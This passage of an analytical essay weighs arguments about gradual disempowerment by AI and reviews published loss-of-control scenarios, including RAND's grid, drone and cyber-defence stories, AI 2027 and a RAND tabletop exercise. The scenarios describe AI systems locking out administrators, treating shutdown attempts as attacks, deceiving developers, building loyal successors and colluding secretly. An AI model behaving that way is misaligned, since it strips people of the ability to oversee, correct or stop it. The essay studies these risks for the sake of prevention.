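One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

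### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that people in these scenarios are too passive. He mainly criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback that makes the problem worse and leaving out feedback that would slow it down. People form opinions about a new technology, organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

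Jedlička expects conflict rather than simple resistance, because some people would defend AI. Their jobs might depend on it, or they might have grown attached to an AI companion. He also thinks a single worldwide outcome is unlikely, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government can control how companies use AI. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI change how AI develops.

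Jedlička is right that the accounts need more detail about opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance is difficult even when people notice what is happening, because those who hold back fall behind those who don't. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen whoever was already in power.

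His own examples suggest that timing matters most. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios needed scripts, and a strike achieves very little once employers no longer need the workers. Workers therefore have the best chance of winning limits on AI early, but at that point many still have good jobs and little reason to protest.

His point about differences between countries is stronger. A country could choose slower growth and keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the most powerful economies might then be those whose people had given up the most control. That would endanger the cautious country, but disempowerment would become global only if a rival forced that country to change course.

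Shareholders would also still own the companies and citizens could still vote, so in principle they could take back whatever they had handed over. But these formal powers can mean little in practice if people rely on AI to use them. A minister might ask an AI system which law to pass, have it write the text and then ask it what the text means. A minister who can compare several independent AI systems and consult human experts has much more real power than one who relies on a single supplier.

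Ownership doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. Britain's landed families started the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and still lost influence to factory owners. If a small group of shareholders did keep control of AI, most people would lose their influence to other people. That could be terrible, but it would be a concentration of power rather than a loss of control over AI.

Markets and regulators could correct some of the damage. A company that ignores its customers normally loses them, although this pressure works only while the customers have money. Regulators can also deal with harm that is too slow for anyone to notice. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which damages health gradually even when no single meal contains enough to make anyone ill. But regulators can take decades to act. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and Algeria,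 the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They expect such rules to buy time at best, because the more a rule cuts profits, the more companies gain by evading it. They also say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process. Lead was easier to regulate in one respect, since few governments depended on lead companies for most of their revenue. The government in the tax example does depend on its AI companies this way, so it would find them much harder to regulate.

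### Is dependence a loss of control?

Everybody depends on electricity, but hardly anyone thinks the power grid is out of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* still lists dependence on AI as one of three ways to lose control of it, alongside someone deliberately releasing a dangerous system and automated AI research that outruns its safeguards. It argues that switching AI off becomes too disruptive once people have forgotten how to manage without it.

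Economic dependence makes AI hard to stop, but people may still be able to direct it. Suppose a city can't run its buses without AI. The council still controls the buses if it can order a new route and check that they follow it. It loses control if it can't tell whether they followed the order, or if the supplier ignores the order and the city has no other supplier to use.

Dependence is therefore better seen as a condition that makes losing control more likely and harder to reverse. The early stages of gradual disempowerment are mostly dependence, because someone still controls each system. Only the final stage, in which people can no longer influence what the economy or the state does, is clearly a loss of control.

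### What figures on jobs and AI use can show

The Deloitte survey and the survey of financial firms suggest that companies are adopting agents quickly but cautiously, often only in pilots. This fits the claim that competition pushes companies to adopt AI, but surveys of use don't measure how many important decisions companies are handing over.

The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had hardly affected pay or working hours in Denmark. The same year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while older workers did better. Both studies mostly cover the time before companies began to use agents widely, so they are a poor guide to how agents will affect jobs.

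Even perfect employment figures couldn't settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, as AI makes the remaining workers more productive, and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages therefore fit both their account and the view that AI simply helps workers, which makes the account hard to test when a warning would be most useful. A small fall in workers' share of income wouldn't prove their account either, because trade and weaker unions can have the same effect.

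Employment is also a poor measure of people's influence over decisions. A company could keep all its staff while its managers approve whatever an AI system recommends. Another could halve its staff and still have managers make every decision themselves. Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how complicated laws are becoming. National statistics offices don't routinely publish these.

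### Armies that don't need soldiers' consent

Governments have needed people to fight for them as well as to work and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need restrains governments because rulers can't badly mistreat the groups from which they recruit soldiers and police, and because individual soldiers can refuse an order. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

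AI could weaken both restraints. Suppose a ruler needs 20,000 soldiers to hold a capital city against protesters. If a few thousand refuse, the attempt may fail. If 200 operators could do the job with armed drones, the ruler would need only their loyalty. AI surveillance might also identify the organisers before a protest began.

At first this danger would come from the ruler rather than from AI, because the ruler would still command the drones. It would become a loss of control over AI if the ruler could no longer command them. In Christiano's story, military leaders give an order and find it ignored, but that requires misaligned systems. Even without misalignment, a government could become unable to give up its automated forces for fear that a rival would defeat it.

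Armed forces are still a long way from this. Drones need pilots, mechanics and people to deliver fuel, any of whom could refuse to help. A country could also automate its army's fighting abroad while its police remained human.

In this military version, control could be lost over decades without any weapon firing by mistake, whereas the usual military account focuses on speed, secrecy and escalation. The chain of command is normally the armed forces' best means of stopping AI, but it adds to the risk once few people remain in it who might refuse an order.

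It also makes the civilian and military settings harder to rank. A government that didn't need workers could still fall if its soldiers refused to defend it, and a government with obedient machines for soldiers would still have to bargain with its workers if it depended on their taxes. People would lose both kinds of leverage only if AI replaced them in the economy and in the armed forces, so slow loss of control is most dangerous when both happen together.

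## Civilian and military routes in published scenarios

People have little experience of serious loss of control over AI, so much of the writing about it consists of scenarios set in the near future. An author who writes one out step by step has to decide where the AI is, who gave it access and why nobody stops it. Those choices show whether the author expects loss of control to start in civilian life or in the armed forces.

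### Twelve scenarios with a price

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the possible effects of future AI and used the results to define their degrees of loss of control. A passage counted as a scenario only if it explained how the outcome came about, through a detailed story or argument, and fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Forty scenarios met both criteria, but only 12 described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost.

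| Outcome | Scenarios | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 | $543.5 trillion each |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | $14.4 trillion and $120 trillion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | $2.3 trillion and $13.3 trillion |
| Economic disruption | 1 | $16.7 trillion |
| War | 1 | $5.5 trillion |
| Manipulation of people | 1 | $6.3 billion a year |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | $3 billion |

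The last two figures conflict with the description of Apollo's graph, in which the cheapest scenario costs $30 billion. If the itemised estimates are right, the cheapest scenario costs only about twice the $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control, a much smaller gap than the graph suggests.

The count of three infrastructure and economic scenarios to one war doesn't show that civilian loss of control is three times as likely. Twelve scenarios is a very small sample, and they aren't independent. They come from eight publications, two of which supply three each, and the best and worst endings of Critch and Russell's production web count as two.

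The categories also describe how a scenario ends rather than where it begins. An engineered pandemic would get the same label whether it started with an AI system in a company's data centre or in an army's laboratory. Stix and colleagues point out that extinction is unusually easy to price, so it may be overrepresented. They also left human disempowerment out of their review because it is so uncertain, which excludes much of gradual disempowerment.

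Sorting the 12 by where the AI was working gives a rather different result, although the quoted passages are short and some cases are debatable. Six begin in ordinary civilian use: the two endings of the production web, an email assistant that makes people distrust each other, a programming assistant that steals money, the failure of a power grid, and the failure of a cyber defence system. Two begin inside AI companies, while the AI is still in training or doing research. One begins in the armed forces, and three have no clear setting.

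The six-to-one ratio of civilian to military scenarios is limited evidence for the civilian account, because the six civilian scenarios come from only three publications, one of which also contains the military scenario. Secrecy probably also lowers the military count, because it makes detailed stories about military AI harder to write, and a review of published work can't include classified war games.

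### The price of a three-month blackout

The cheaper infrastructure scenario is about an AI that causes blackouts. The original story doesn't give a cost, so Stix and colleagues assumed that 5–15% of electricity demand in the EU and the United States would go unmet for three months. They then multiplied the missing electricity by its value to customers:

cost = unmet demand × value of each megawatt-hour

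The two economies use about 6,570 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year, or roughly 1,640 million in three months. Each undelivered MWh costs them $10,000–15,000, dozens of times what households pay for one, because a factory without power also loses production.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet | 5% | 15% |
| Electricity not delivered | 82 million MWh | 246 million MWh |
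| Value per MWh | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

Apollo's published table gives the low estimate as $0.82 billion, which is a thousand times too small. This must be a misprint, because 82 million times $10,000 is $820 billion, and the reported average of $2.26 trillion is correct only if the low estimate is $0.82 trillion. The mistake matters because $0.82 billion would fall below the threshold for loss of control.

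The calculation is still rough, because the value per MWh comes from a study of Texas and applies to outages of 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, people might adapt by moving work to hours when they had power, which would lower the cost per MWh. Or the damage might build up as water systems and food supplies failed. The Texas study doesn't show which effect would be larger. But this hardly affects whether the scenario exceeds Apollo's threshold, because even the low estimate is about $9 billion a day and would pass $1.4 billion within four hours.

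The prices don't support the claim that military failures do more damage, since the war costs more than one infrastructure failure and less than the other. But Stix and colleagues priced the war and the failure of the cyber defence system differently, so the gap between $5.5 trillion and $13.3 trillion reflects the methods more than the settings. For the war, they used two estimates of the trade that a conflict over Taiwan would disrupt, and left out the cost of the fighting itself. For the cyber defence system, they estimated the cost of a hurricane hitting the whole United States as hard as Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, and averaged it with a much lower estimate based on Hurricane Sandy. That figure may well be too high, because it includes damage to houses, which an AI that paralyses ports and hospitals wouldn't cause.

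### A grid, a drone fleet and a security program

Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND wrote the two infrastructure scenarios and the war scenario for a blog post, *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025). None of the three depends on an AI far more intelligent than people. Stix and colleagues quote or summarise their main events.

In the first scenario, American power companies hand over more and more of the grid to AI systems that turn out to have the wrong goal. The systems start causing blackouts to balance supply and demand. Worried customers buy batteries, and charging them increases demand, so the systems black out more areas and restrict battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. They also cut power to military bases, which they treat as inefficient users. China accuses the United States of releasing destabilising AI and threatens to intervene. Countries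 eventually remove AI from their infrastructure, but public services get worse without it.

The loop between blackouts and batteries is the most useful part of this story because it shows how a system could make its own problem worse while following its goal. It is harder to believe that the systems could shut people out completely, because an AI couldn't easily stop crews from closing breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. The story becomes more plausible if companies have got rid of the manual controls or the crews who know how to use them.

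The war scenario begins when a military AI misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones to jam signals. The drones kill nobody, but China responds quickly and both sides mobilise more AI. Other countries in the region then deploy autonomous defences with little supervision, and the systems keep misreading each other. Skirmishes become common, trade routes close and diplomacy fails.

This crisis would leave governments time to talk, unlike a flash war. They could withdraw the drones after the first incident or agree on what each side's systems may treat as an attack. The war therefore depends on repeated failures by political leaders as well as the AI's first mistake. Such failures are plausible, but they make the scenario partly about an ordinary arms race. Kalra and Boudreaux set the first incident in late 2025, and no such clash is known to have happened. That doesn't refute the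 mechanism they describe, but it is a reason not to read their dates as forecasts.

In the third scenario, companies and public bodies quickly adopt an AI that defends their computers, because it greatly reduces successful attacks. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security. It locks administrators out because it treats slow human decisions as a risk, then treats attempts to shut it down as attacks. Services at hospitals, ports and banks become extremely slow. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI is also in the backups and in firmware (the basic software built into devices), so recovery is slow and the United States needs foreign aid.

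Of the three, this is the most convincing as a civilian loss of control, because the AI starts with the permissions it needs. A security program has to be able to block users and remove software. CrowdStrike's faulty update, which did not involve AI, showed how much damage such a program can do. The obvious precaution is to keep some administrator accounts and backups where the AI can't reach them. Companies would have to do this while the AI was working well and the extra expense looked unnecessary.

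### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, appeared in April 2025 and is probably the best-known scenario of this kind. It begins at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI agents to speed up its own research. Each generation of agents helps build the next, until the work moves too fast for the human researchers to follow. China steals one of the models, and the American and Chinese governments come to see AI development as a race they must win.

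OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that their newest agent is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, they restrict the agent, then shut it down and build models whose reasoning people can check. In the other, they keep using it because China is close behind. The agent designs a successor loyal to itself, which the government and armed forces come to rely on. The rivalry with China provides a reason to build large numbers of robots and weapons. The American and Chinese AIs later reach a secret agreement, which people welcome as a peace deal. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones to kill the survivors.

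Apollo counts this second ending as one of its four extinctions. People lose control during AI research at a private company, and the AI uses the armed forces later, so neither the civilian nor the military account fits it well. The arms race still matters a great deal, because fear of China is the main reason the committee doesn't stop. Preventing this outcome would require acting inside the company before either the economy or the military depended on the agent. The break-in at Hugging Face also began in a company's own work on its models, so this part of the story looks less speculative than it did in 2025.

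The last steps are much harder to assess. They require an AI that can deceive two governments for years and then kill nearly everyone without any group of people organising a defence. Evidence that agents can break out of a test doesn't show that they could do this.

### Officials in the Robot Insurgency exercise

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) described an exercise at RAND that tested how people would respond once control of AI was lost. They ran it four times from the spring of 2025, with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the others were RAND or outside analysts. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

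In the first half of the game, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their goals are unknown.

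The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent any Chinese move against Taiwan. If rogue agents were responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They saw that they couldn't do both. Wrongly blaming China in the first week could therefore start a confrontation with the country whose help they needed most.

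A week is a reasonable time to allow for working out who is responsible for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were responsible, and it had better access to the evidence than any government would. Nobody died in that attack, so there was little pressure to retaliate before the culprit was known.

The players also doubted that the government could stop the agents. They wanted to shut down dangerous machines and unplug vulnerable infrastructure, but didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers, and some players thought that an off switch would have to be physically built into each machine. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which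 can destroy electronics over a wide area, including equipment needed for the recovery.

Players found some measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as better defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In one run, players pointed out that agents on this scale would probably have compromised ordinary phone and computer networks, so officials would need a separate, secure way to talk to companies and allies.

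The exercise is reasonable evidence about how prepared officials feel, but not about how likely the crisis is. Its designers chose to focus on loss of control and told the players that the agents had already spread. They don't explain who built the agents or how the agents escaped. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at that point, partly because the designers had let the agents spread so far. Boudreaux also helped to write the grid, drone and cyber defence scenarios, so their similarities to this one are not independent confirmation.

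### Newer scenarios and one from a military university

In March 2025 about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa for a workshop that the Canadian government helped to organise. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), describes five possible situations in 2030, which differ mainly in how capable AI has become, whether people can control it and how many countries or companies have the most advanced systems.

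The slow civilian danger appears at a lower level of AI capability than the military one, so it would come first if capability grows step by step. Gradual disempowerment appears in a scenario where AI is still less capable than people overall and users can mostly control it, but society as a whole has become vulnerable. "Hyperwar" appears at a later stage, when two or more rivals each have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

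The rivals in the hyperwar scenario can control their AI, at least at first, so a war between them would not necessarily count as a loss of control. The same workshop treats rogue superintelligence as a separate scenario, which could begin in a civilian or a military setting.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers several ways in which very capable AI could turn out badly, including catastrophic misuse and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries. The author guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess", with many contributing factors and no identifiable single cause. If that is right, asking whether the civilian or the military route is more likely may be the wrong question. But a category that includes every combination of causes is likely to be judged the most probable in any such comparison, because it covers so many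 possibilities.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes a much more dramatic and purely military scenario. On 27 May 2030, an American AI takes total control of the country's security and defence systems. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AI decides that this is almost certainly a threat and responds. The two AIs destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, setting humanity back to the seventeenth century. Such a large setback isn't credible as it stands, because engineers would still be alive and libraries would still have books on how to build an engine.

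### Where the armed forces come in

The table compares the six scenarios that describe a particular chain of events. The entries on what could have stopped the AI are mostly inferences, because the scenarios focus on what went wrong.

| Scenario | Where the AI was deployed | How it gained reach | Harm | What could have stopped it | Role of the military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Power companies | Companies gave it more control over time | Blackouts and unrest | Manual controls it couldn't override | Victim |
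| Drone fleet | Armed forces watching China | It could launch drones, and rivals deployed AI in response | Skirmishes and closed trade routes | Human approval for launches, and talks after the first incident | Origin |
| Cyber defence | Government, banks, hospitals and transport | Rapid adoption and power over who could log in | Paralysed public services | Separate administrator accounts and backups | None described |
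| *AI 2027*, worse ending | An AI company's research | It designed its successor, which the state then adopted | Extinction | A decision to shut it down when staff found the deception | Tool |
| Robot Insurgency | Not specified | It spread through networks and connected machines | 26 deaths at first, then damage to economies and armed forces worldwide | Faster detection and built-in off switches | Victim |
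| *Strong Artificial Intelligence* | American defence systems | It took total control of them | Collapse of modern technology | Controls outside the AI's reach, before the 12 hours began | Origin |

Control is first lost in the military in only two of the six scenarios, but the military has some part in five. In the grid scenario, a civilian failure leads China to threaten the United States. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, an attack on civilian machines led players to discuss a military response to China before they knew who was responsible. Both begin in civilian systems and involve the misunderstandings feared in the military account. A country could therefore reduce the danger of war by making its power grid safer, even if no weapon was connected to an AI.

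Most of the best opportunities to stop the AI also come before the crisis, when somebody decides what it may do or whether to keep a means of control that it can't reach. Once people are fighting the system, the remaining options are slow or destructive. This fits the evidence from real outages, but it may also reflect how people write scenarios, since few would publish one in which an engineer notices the fault in the first week and switches the AI off.

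### What a scenario is evidence of

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but can't make it more likely. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the second event can't happen without the first. Likewise, a scenario in which an AI causes blackouts, provokes China and cuts off military bases can't be more likely than one in which an AI causes blackouts, even though it is easier to picture.

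Counting scenarios doesn't solve this, because authors don't pick them at random. Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose theirs to draw attention to neglected risks. Once a risk is well known, authors may write fewer scenarios about it even though the danger is the same. The number can also rise after a popular story such as *AI 2027*, when other authors write their own versions. The counts are evidence of what authors expect or think their readers should worry about, not of how often each route would occur.

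A scenario is more useful as a description of a mechanism that people can check step by step. A power company can find out whether its grid software can overrule the control room, and a hospital can test whether its staff could still log in if the security program tried to lock them out. If the software can't overrule the control room and the staff could still log in, those particular routes are closed, however many scenarios describe them.

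Exercises can test responses in a similar way. Smith and colleagues plan to run the Robot Insurgency again, and may give players some of the help they asked for, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If those players stop threatening China and start cooperating with it in the first week, that would be a good reason to invest in faster identification, though it wouldn't be evidence of how likely the attack is.
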